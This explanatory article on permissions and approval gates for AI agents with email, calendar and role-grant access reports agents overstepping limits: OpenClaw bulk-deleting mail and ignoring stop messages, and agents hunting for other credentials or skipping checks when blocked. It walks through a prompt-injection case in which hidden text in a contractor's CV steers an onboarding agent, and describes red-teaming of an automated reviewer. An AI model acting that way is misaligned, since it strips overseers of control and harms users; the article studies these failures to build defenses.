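OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 Microsoft permissions for the email app, including Mail.Send.Shared, which allows sending from shared mailboxes. An administrator of the company's ChatGPT workspace reviews the request first and can switch off some optional permissions. To remove a required permission, the administrator must disable every action that depends on it, sometimes in other Microsoft apps as well.

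The request then goes to a Microsoft Entra administrator, who may not be the person who selected the permissions. Microsoft's confirmation screen has no checkboxes, so the administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request. To remove a single permission, they have to cancel, ask a colleague to change the selection and start again. Many administrators will probably accept the request instead. The request can also include permissions for "upcoming" actions, so a company may consent to a capability before ChatGPT offers it.

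Even after consent is given and Microsoft grants the permission, Alice cannot send anything until the workspace administrator enables the action. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), an administrator who selects all read and write actions also turns on automatic access to any action that OpenAI adds later. If the existing permissions cover a new write action, employees could then get it without anyone at the company reviewing it. Administrators can also restrict an action's arguments, which Microsoft's own scope cannot do. For example, they can allow only recipients at approved domains.

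ChatGPT can't give Alice access to the support mailbox, so the Microsoft account she connected must already have it in Exchange. Her Exchange rights also determine whether the customer sees a message from the support team or one from Alice on the team's behalf.

Finally, ChatGPT may show Alice an approval prompt. Depending on the company's setting, it asks before every action, before every change, or only before higher-risk actions. It refuses some higher-risk actions outright. OpenAI does not let members of a managed workspace save "Always allow" as their answer.

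OpenAI's documents differ on whether this last layer always applies. The whitepaper says ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions, but OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes an "Allow all actions" setting, available for some apps, that removes the extra prompts. A company may need to check whether its own Outlook app asks for confirmation.

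Every layer has to allow the email, so it can't be sent if either the Entra administrator refuses the scope or Alice refuses approval. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting apps in ChatGPT*, an action may also fail because the app doesn't support it or a safety protection blocked it. Even if Alice sees an error, the email may have been sent. OpenAI advises users to check Outlook before they repeat a send. Otherwise, Alice could approve the same email twice.

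### Broad or narrow, with or without a gate

Each combination of scope and gate fails in its own way.

| | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad scope** | One mistake or hidden instruction can affect every mailbox, and nobody sees the action first. | One wrong approval can do the same damage. A call that bypasses the gate meets no other limit. |
| **Narrow scope** | The damage stays within the scope, but nothing stops the mistakes that the scope allows. | Wrong approvals still do some damage. Work slows down, and staff may press for broader access. |

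An approval gate only partly protects a token with a broad scope, because the gate usually sits in the harness, while the API accepts the token from any program that has it. If an attacker steals the token, or a developer adds a tool and forgets the gate, the API will accept the call without approval. A gate on sending also doesn't limit what the agent reads. Many companies will still find a broad scope with a gate the most tempting option, because one consent covers every future task and the approvals look like protection.

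A narrow scope without an approval gate works for actions whose worst result the company can accept, such as sorting the mail in one mailbox. It works poorly for external messages, because an agent that can send from only one mailbox can still promise a customer a refund that nobody agreed to.

A narrow scope with a gate is the safest combination, but the scope tends to widen over time. In its July 2026 guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a Reader role because its first task only involves reading. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role, and rarely reviews it afterwards.

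### Extra access for one task

In Microsoft's approach, called just-in-time elevation, the agent keeps the same identity throughout and has a minimal role by default. When a task needs more access, the agent gets a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action. Its access automatically returns to the default when the task ends.

The guidance also recommends step-up approval, an additional approval for a high-impact action such as a deletion, an export or a change of privileges. This approval is still necessary after elevation. Suppose an agent with read access finds 40 duplicate customer records, and an administrator gives it permission to delete for 30 minutes. During that time, its token may allow it to delete any customer record, including thousands that have no duplicate. A step-up approval on the deletion lets the administrator see the 40 records and allow only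 that call.

Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. It also says every service should check the agent's role and scope on each call, because a service that relies on an earlier check could keep accepting requests after the temporary access has ended.

Microsoft's access packages, which are bundles of permissions that expire, can put much of this into practice. An administrator can require one, two or three stages of approval before an agent receives a package. If the agent's sponsor asks for an extension, the approvers may have to decide again. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, permissions that an administrator assigns directly have no such controls. An agent identity can receive API permissions through a package, but not application roles.

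### Stopping a task and revoking its access

Stopping an agent that does something wrong prevents the harness from making more calls in that run, but the agent's token and the consent behind it remain valid. Another run could use them, and so could someone who has stolen the token. According to OpenAI, tightening the approval settings in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app or revoke access the user has already granted.

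Revoking access can take more than one step because agents often depend on two kinds of credential. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT stores a refresh credential and exchanges it for short-lived access tokens when it needs to call an app. Cancelling an access token achieves little while the refresh credential can produce another, and even after the refresh credential is cancelled, the latest access token may work until it expires. Microsoft therefore asks companies to have a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and to test it as they test other features.

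To shut down an agent properly, a company should:

1. Stop the current run and pause any schedule or event that could start another.
2. Disconnect the account or withdraw the consent, so that the agent cannot get new tokens.
3. Invalidate the tokens already issued, or find out when they expire.
4. Look for effects that continue without a token, such as a forwarding rule or a role the agent gave to someone.
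5. Try a harmless call with the old credentials and confirm that the API refuses it.

Revoking an agent's access without stopping the agent causes errors in the middle of its task. The agent may leave the work half done, and may look for another tool that still works.

### Microsoft's 2026 consent change

Employees often connect an agent to their own mail without involving the IT department, and Microsoft has made this harder. Its default consent policy lists permissions that employees cannot grant to third-party applications by themselves. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* traces how the list grew. Microsoft added four permissions for files and sites in August 2025, then 24 in November, mainly for mail, calendars, chats and meetings. The eight it added in June 2026 cover contacts, tasks and the list of people a user works with. Microsoft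 planned to finish the rollout by early July, according to its notice, which the IT company itelio reposted.

Under this policy, an employee who wants to connect a new agent to Outlook will usually need an administrator to approve it. ChatGPT's Outlook app, for example, requests permission to read mail as well as two of the newly restricted permissions, People.Read and Contacts.ReadWrite. Microsoft exempts popular mail programs. In March 2026, it listed six, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird but not ChatGPT.

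The change leaves several gaps. Existing consents keep working, so an agent that an employee connected in May can still read the same contacts. Companies with their own consent policy are unaffected. Mail.Send is not among the 36 permissions in Topedia's table, so an employee who cannot let an agent read their mail may still be able to let it send mail in their name, unless another company rule forbids it. A company that worries about external messages should restrict Mail.Send in its own policy.

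Requiring an administrator's approval can also make the permission broader. An employee's consent covers only that employee's data, but the Entra administrator who accepts ChatGPT's request consents for the whole organisation, so one person's wish to connect a mailbox can lead to a permission that covers everyone. Each employee still has to connect an account. In larger workspaces, the firm can also restrict the app to certain roles, and it should set those roles before it consents.

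Agents with their own identity in Microsoft's system cannot show a user a consent prompt, so an administrator has to authorise their delegated permissions in advance, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026). In the preview of Microsoft's agent identities, the usual workflow for requesting an administrator's consent did not work properly for agents, and Microsoft told users to contact their administrators directly.

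### Giving the contractor access

The onboarding agent can do its job without permission to assign roles or send mail. A manager has asked it to give a contractor access to a project application and to email a welcome pack to the contractor's private address. It needs two delegated permissions, which an administrator authorises in advance:

- EntitlementMgmt-SubjectAccess.ReadWrite lets the agent submit access requests for the manager. Microsoft describes it as the least privileged permission for requests by ordinary users, and the policy on each access package still determines who may request it.
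- Mail.ReadWrite, which the agent uses only as its own user account, lets it write drafts in its own mailbox but not send them.

The agent also has a tool that opens the personnel record of the one contractor the manager named. The agent does not have EntitlementManagement.ReadWrite.All, the permission to assign packages directly, which Microsoft blocks for agents.

The work then proceeds as follows:

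1. The personnel department creates an account for the contractor, records the private email address and enters the manager as the contractor's line manager.
2. The agent requests an access package for the contractor. The package contains one ordinary role in the project application and lasts 90 days, the length of the contract.
3. The project lead approves or denies the request. If the lead approves it, Microsoft's system assigns the role, so the agent never makes the grant itself.
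4. The agent fills in a template for the welcome email, attaches the pack and saves the draft in its own mailbox.
5. A small program with no language model compares the recipient with the address in the personnel record, and the attachment with the current welcome pack. If both match, it shows the draft to the manager.
6. The manager approves the draft, and the program sends exactly that version. The program can send mail from the agent's mailbox and no other.
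7. After 90 days the role lapses, unless someone requests an extension and the project lead approves it.

The project lead decides on the request because the lead, not the manager, is responsible for the application.

Microsoft's *Change approval and requestor information settings for an access package* says that approvers cannot approve their own requests. But Rebeladmin, a blog for IT administrators, describes an option that skips the approval stage when a manager is both the requester and the approver. If the firm turned this on and made the manager the approver, a request that the agent submitted in the manager's name could go through without anyone seeing it.

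The firm should also test the request step before relying on it. Microsoft's *Request access package on-behalf-of other identities* describes how managers can request packages for their direct reports through a web portal. If the agent cannot submit the same request through Microsoft Graph, it can prepare the details for the manager to submit.

### The same task with a malicious CV

Suppose the contractor's CV, which is part of the personnel record, contains instructions in white text on a white background. The agent reads them and tries to follow them all. The table shows how far each attempt gets.

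| What the agent attempts | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Assign the contractor an administrator role | The agent's token lacks the permission, so Microsoft Graph refuses. |
| Request a package that contains the administrator role | The package's policy, if managers may not request it. Otherwise its approver has to refuse. |
| Keep the contractor's access for five years | The package ends the access after 90 days. |
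| Send the welcome pack to a stranger | The sending program finds that the address does not match the record. |
| Attach another employee's file | The agent cannot open the file, and the program accepts only the welcome pack. |
| Forward its own mail to an outside address | The agent's token does not allow it to change mailbox settings. |
| Give a false reason in the access request | Only the project lead can stop this. |
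| Promise higher pay in the welcome email | Only the manager can stop this. |

Scopes and fixed rules block most of these attempts even when nobody notices the attack. The false reason and the promise of higher pay get further because the agent is using permissions it should have, on the right request and the right email, and only the text is harmful. A stricter template could remove the promise, but the project lead still needs to know that the reason in a request may come from the contractor's own CV.

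The attacker in this example is the approved recipient, as a malicious customer would be, so the address check would not stop the agent from copying the team's salary figures into the welcome email. The limit on what the agent can read prevents this, with the manager as a backup.

If the agent had broad permissions and the same two approvals were in place, the firm would depend far more on the project lead and the manager. An agent with Mail.Send permission for every mailbox could email the stranger directly if the hidden text led it to a tool without an approval gate.

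### Runs with nobody present

Both approvals in the onboarding case need someone to be there to answer, but many agents run overnight or are triggered by events. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a new Gmail message can start a task, and that a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total. An outsider may therefore be able to start an agent by sending an email. If the agent reaches an action that requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it.

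Pausing until someone approves is the safe default, but circumstances can change during the wait. An agent that requests approval at 2 a.m. to move a meeting may not get it until 9 a.m., when an attendee has already made other plans. The software should therefore check the calendar again after approval, before making the change. Extra access should begin only once someone has approved the action. Otherwise, 30 minutes of access may expire while everyone is asleep, or a longer period may leave the agent with unnecessary access all night.

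OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that employees build, share with colleagues and run on a schedule. Their write actions require approval by default, but for some apps the builder can choose "Never ask", which lets the agent act without approval. The builder sets the approvals for each agent, and the workspace's general approval settings apply only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. An administrator who chooses "Always ask" for the workspace could easily assume, wrongly, that the setting also covers these agents.

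Unattended agents may also no longer be limited by each user's own access rights. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent in Slack generally uses a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause the run for each person to sign in. Everyone who can use the agent then acts through the same account. If that account can open the finance mailbox, a colleague without access to the mailbox may be able to see its contents by asking the agent. OpenAI recommends a service account with only the access the agent needs, and warns builders about connecting their personal accounts.

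With "Never ask" and a shared connection, the agent is still limited by scopes, enabled actions and any rules on arguments, but it acts without a prompt and the individual user's limits don't apply. The builder can add a rule on arguments by describing it in ordinary language and reviewing the version ChatGPT generates. For example, a rule might let the agent send mail only to one domain. These rules restrict what the agent asks an app to do, but they don't filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent that may not search mail for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing that word through another search.

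An unattended agent should complete only tasks whose worst outcome is acceptable under these limits, and prepare the rest for someone to approve. The calendar agent could move meetings between colleagues overnight, as long as software checks the attendees before each change, and propose changes to meetings with outside guests for approval in the morning. The onboarding agent can run at any hour, because its access request and draft email have no effect until a person approves them.

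## What makes an approval gate sound?

An approval gate works only if the agent has no way around it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had only an instruction to wait for approval. She had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it, "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

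This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness compressed the earlier part, a step called compaction. According to Yue, this removed the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting her mail in bulk. She sent it several messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going until she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

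Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but an instruction that an agent has followed for weeks is easy to confuse with a control.

### Instructions and enforced checks

Yue's instruction and her later messages were text that the model could follow or ignore. No software blocked the model from running the delete command. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes the safety text in the agent's own instructions as "advisory". For enforcement, it recommends limits on tools, approvals for commands, and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment).

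After the incident, the agent wrote a new rule into its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". OpenClaw adds the main memory file to the prompt on every turn, so a rule stored there should survive compaction. But OpenClaw shortens the file if it grows too long, and the model can fail to follow the rule even when it is in the prompt.

Even an enforced check can depend on text that may be lost. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that the classifier looks for this boundary in the conversation at each check, so the boundary can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings that forbids the action.

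Yue's task didn't need a gate. The agent only had to read mail and make suggestions, and with the gmail.readonly scope, Gmail would have blocked every deletion. For tasks that involve a dangerous action, OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment service can enforce its own threshold on every payment, including payments from a program that bypasses the harness.

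Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a gate of this kind. At a risky step, the workflow software pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application. The reviewer approves or refuses there, and the application uses the token to report the decision to the workflow. An agent without access to the token or the application's credentials can't get past this gate by writing that someone has approved.

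The gate's own settings need protection too. OpenClaw's configuration tool blocks changes to the settings that control command approval. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running scientific computations in which agents may edit a user's project files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a job to the shared computers always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

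A sound gate also blocks the action when the check itself fails. If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Otherwise, any outage would let actions through without review.

### What the approver sees

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. A raw API call rarely makes these clear. For example, the Microsoft Graph call that assigns an app role contains only long identifiers, so software has to look up the matching names.

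Suppose the onboarding agent requests access for the contractor. A poor request to the project lead might read:

> The onboarding agent wants to use Microsoft Graph to update access for a new starter. Allow?

The project lead can't tell from this who would get access to what. A good request would contain the following:

| Field | What the project lead sees |
|---|---|
| Person | Jan Novak, contractor, new account |
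| Role | Contributor |
| Resource | Riverside project application |
| Access now | None |
| Access after approval | Can read and edit Riverside documents. Cannot add people or change settings. |
| Ends | 7 March 2027, automatically |
| Requested by | Ellen Moss, line manager, through the onboarding agent |
| Agent's reason (unchecked) | Starts on Monday and will work on Riverside |

The rows for access before and after show what would change, which may not be clear from the role's name. In the billing case at Anthropic, anyone who read a row with the words "full control of the whole account" would have seen Claude's mistake.

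A poor request to send the welcome pack could be just as short:

> Send the welcome email to Jan Novak?

The manager needs to see the message as the contractor would receive it:

| Field | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Sender | onboarding@firm.example, the agent's own mailbox |
| Recipients | jan.novak@mail.example. Outside the firm. Matches the personnel record. Nobody copied. |
| Subject | Your first day |
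| Full text | Dear Jan, welcome to the firm. Your first day is Monday 7 December. The attached pack explains how to sign in and whom to call if something goes wrong. Kind regards, the onboarding team |
| Attachment | Welcome pack, 12 pages, current version, with a link to open it |

A summary such as "welcome email with start date" would still fit a message that also promised higher pay. If the recipient is a mailing list, the approval request should name the people on it, or at least those outside the organisation. The sender matters because a promise from a manager's address carries more weight than one from an onboarding mailbox.

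An approval prompt can misstate the action it describes, so the software should fill in the prompt's fields from the tool call itself and from company records. It should also label anything the agent wrote.

Sources disagree about how much of the agent's reasoning a reviewer should see. AWS says reviewers should see the reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated reviewer never sees Claude's explanations, because Claude might talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read those explanations and the results of tool calls. A human reviewer usually needs some reason for a request, but could be persuaded in the same way. The safest place for the agent's reason is below the verified facts, with a label like the one in the first table.

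Showing the reviewer everything would make the important facts hard to find. AWS suggests highlighting the few facts that matter to the decision and storing the full record where the reviewer can open it.

### Tying the approval to the action

European payment law already solves a similar problem. The EBA, the European Union's banking authority, explains that when a customer pays online, the bank must link the customer's authentication to a specific amount and payee. Under Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication produces a code that is valid only for that combination. Any change to either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the details on the customer's screen from tampering.

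An approval gate for agents can work in much the same way:

1. The software saves the exact call, including any attachments, along with the facts it looked up for the approver.
2. It computes a hash of all this, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the saved data changes.
3. If the approver accepts, the gate stores the fingerprint with the approver's name and an expiry time.
4. Just before the action, the software looks up the facts again and computes a new fingerprint.
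5. If the fingerprints match and the approval is unused and still valid, the software makes the call once and marks the approval as used. Otherwise it asks again.

The second look-up is necessary because the same call can have a different effect an hour later. For example, an administrator may have given the role more permissions in the meantime.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval for some commands covers the exact command and the folder it runs in. For a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and refuses to run the file if it has changed since the approval. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort, and a script that loads other files could still behave differently if those files change. Claude Code can similarly deny an action if another program changed the action's input after the review.

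The payment rules allow one code for a batch of payments, valid for the total amount and the listed payees. As worded, this rule doesn't fix each payee's share. A gate for batches of agent actions should be stricter and tie the approval to every item on the list.

Approval gates commonly err by treating a vague instruction as consent. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the code's shared history.

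Claude Code lifts a block only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch, the line of work that the command would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user clearly makes it a standing approval.

The target of an action can be as unclear as the action itself. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent guessed which job to cancel, and that job could have belonged to a colleague.

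Some actions are so routine that asking for approval every time is wasteful. AWS accepts standing approvals if each covers only a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and if someone can audit and revoke it. It advises companies to exclude riskier actions or require fresh confirmation at set intervals. "Send the current welcome pack to the private address in the personnel record" is narrow enough for a standing approval, but "Send email to contractors" is too broad because it would cover any text and any attachment. Similarly, when a user enters automatic mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that lets Claude run arbitrary Python code, because that rule would let dangerous commands skip the review.

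### Who should decide

Users are the right people to approve actions that mainly affect them. They know what they asked for, so they can tell whether an email in their name or a change to their own calendar is what they meant. AWS likewise recommends simple confirmation prompts when the application's user is also the approver, and a separate workflow when someone else has to review the action.

The owner of a resource should decide who gets access to it, so the project lead, rather than Alice, approves the contractor's role. An IT administrator could grant the same role, but probably doesn't know who works on the project and could check little more than whether the form is complete.

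An administrator should decide on any grant that reaches beyond a single owner's area, such as an application permission covering every mailbox. Grants that broad and very large payments should require two approvers, because one careless or dishonest person could otherwise cause enormous damage. Both approvers need to see the full request, because the second approval may add very little if the second person sees only that a colleague has already said yes.

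Another rule, separation of duties, prevents anyone from both requesting and approving a sensitive action. Claude Code's automated reviewer applies this rule to code. By default, it blocks Claude from approving its own proposed changes or merging changes that no person has approved.

An approval gate should treat an agent and the person it acts for as one party. If Alice's agent requests access in her name, her approval confirms that the agent understood her, but it isn't an independent check on her request. Approval from another of her agents wouldn't be one either.

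AWS suggests that the rules for how much approval an action needs should also account for warning signs, such as an unusual number of requests or an odd time of day.

An approval gate must also handle requests when the approver is away. AWS recommends a time limit for each request. If it expires, the system can pass the request to another reviewer or to management, or apply a safe default, usually blocking the action. An unanswered request should never count as approved. The company must also choose substitute approvers carefully, because sending the contractor's request to the manager who made it would undo the separation of duties.

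For each decision, AWS wants a record of the reviewer, the operation, the outcome, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response. The organisation using the agent should also keep the request exactly as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer overlooked a wrong address or was never shown it. The times are useful because approving a long email in two seconds suggests approval fatigue, in which people accept prompts without reading them.

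### After a refusal

An approver who refuses a request may want the agent to correct it and ask again ("the address is wrong") or to drop the matter ("this contractor must not have access"). The gate should let the approver say which, and pass on the reason. OpenAI says operators should know which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, because unexplained blocks can push people towards less controlled tools. One of Amazon's designs lets the application change the arguments of a call instead of rejecting it. If an approver corrects a call this way, the approval should cover only the corrected version.

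A refusal should apply more broadly than an approval, ruling out substitutes for the refused action as well as the action itself. If a project lead refuses to give a contractor access to the project's files, the agent shouldn't email the files to the contractor instead. No software can recognise every such substitute, but Claude Code has a useful rule for boundaries that a user states in conversation. Each boundary applies until the user lifts it, even if Claude concludes that the conditions for lifting it have been met.

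When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. The user can find the action in a list of recent blocks and approve another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses automatic review and asks the user to approve actions manually. Automatic review resumes once the user approves the pending action. Users cannot change either threshold.

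A limit on attempts matters because each one gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 49% after three attempts and 67% after five. Real attempts are not independent, and a reviewer who has just refused a request will probably be more careful the second time. But a different reviewer may not know about the first refusal, so a repeated request should show any earlier refusals.

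Claude Code's limit on blocked actions is weaker for unattended runs, which usually have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic described ending such a run when it reached the limit. According to its current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This prevents one mistaken block from ending a long job, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. A company whose agents send mail or request access overnight should set its own limit and end any run that reaches it.

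Agents sometimes look for other routes when they are blocked. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, an agent's software release failed a check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate what its reviewer should block, so they don't show how often agents do this.

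In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to blocked actions. They gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks, with and without the kinds of limits that companies impose, such as restricted internet access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest limits, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up, and the share of runs that failed because they stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Runs that hit the internet restriction had 10.5 blocked attempts on average.

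The researchers also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two of the tasks. Costs had roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when it couldn't download the finished version.

Compiling a tool is a legitimate way to finish a task, and the agents saw only ordinary errors, with nothing to tell them that the limits were deliberate. The experiment therefore shows that they persisted after an obstacle, not that they defied a person's decision. But an agent can't respect a refusal that looks like a technical fault, so a gate should return a message that clearly says a reviewer has refused the action. For serious refusals, the harness should also remove the tools that could achieve the same effect until a person responds.

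## Do reviewers catch the dangerous actions?

People who approve an agent's actions one after another miss most of the dangerous ones. Automated reviewers catch far more in published tests, but most of these tests involve programming, and the company that ran the largest one sells the reviewer. The agent's own model can also prevent harm by pausing for confirmation before it acts. Recent models usually pause, but only when they identify a step as important enough.

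### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human and automated review. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no harm.

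The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the automated reviewer alone.

Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts also has some reason to expect another. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

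The testers probably did worse than they would at work, because they had no project of their own to protect and lost nothing if they approved a bad command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

The 89% alone doesn't show that the reviewer can tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured the false-alarm rate separately in March, when the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

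### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, but that doesn't by itself prove they are careless, since most prompts are for harmless commands. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic contrasts this with the plans Claude sometimes presents before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. Many of those users probably wanted a different approach, so the figure isn't a detection rate either. But it suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command in the middle of a job.

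Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

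According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners may also keep approving requests because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. These approvals may not reflect growing trust, so a company should be wary of tools that relax their checks after a long run of them.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with automated review, using data from May and June 2026. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. "Serious" meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

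This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually may do riskier work, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in each mode. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be far lower.

### Do people do better with email?

People might catch a larger share of the dangerous actions when they review external messages and role grants than when they review shell commands. An email to a customer is in ordinary language, while a shell command can be hard to read even for a programmer. In many offices, external messages and role grants also come up less often than commands do in a coding session.

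*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approvals for email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each of its 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
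| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. With the best prompt they caught about 76%. Most of the gain came from showing more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more.

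These volunteers had an easier job than most approvers because they made only 12 decisions and, on average, half the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert. The study's detection rates are therefore probably too high for everyday work, while Anthropic's may be too low.

Some unsafe emails looked harmless. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The final request, to send a report to an approved auditor, looks normal, so a reviewer has to know where the attachment's contents came from to spot the problem. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed prompts.

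Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

Their answers varied with the action. Only 7 of 34 people allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling, while 12 allowed it to read private messages and 30 allowed it to call the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome the call, so some of these approvals reflect preference rather than a failure to notice. But the low figure for the public post suggests that people are more careful about at least some messages to outsiders.

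No comparable study of role grants appears to exist. The evidence consists of individual cases, such as the billing role grant that Claude Code's reviewer blocked. A role grant may also be harder to judge than an email, because the approver has to know what the role allows.

### How accurate are automated reviewers?

Anthropic tested the first version of Claude Code's reviewer on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The last set is the most realistic, but it is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

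The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would be very frustrating in a coding session with hundreds of commands. It might still be a good trade for rare actions. If a company's agents proposed 40 role grants a day, the first stage would wrongly stop three or four at that rate.

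In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested deliberately ambiguous requests and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's figure, though they caution against comparing the two directly.

Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the reviewer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging because it means the changes helped with more than the examples Apollo had shared.

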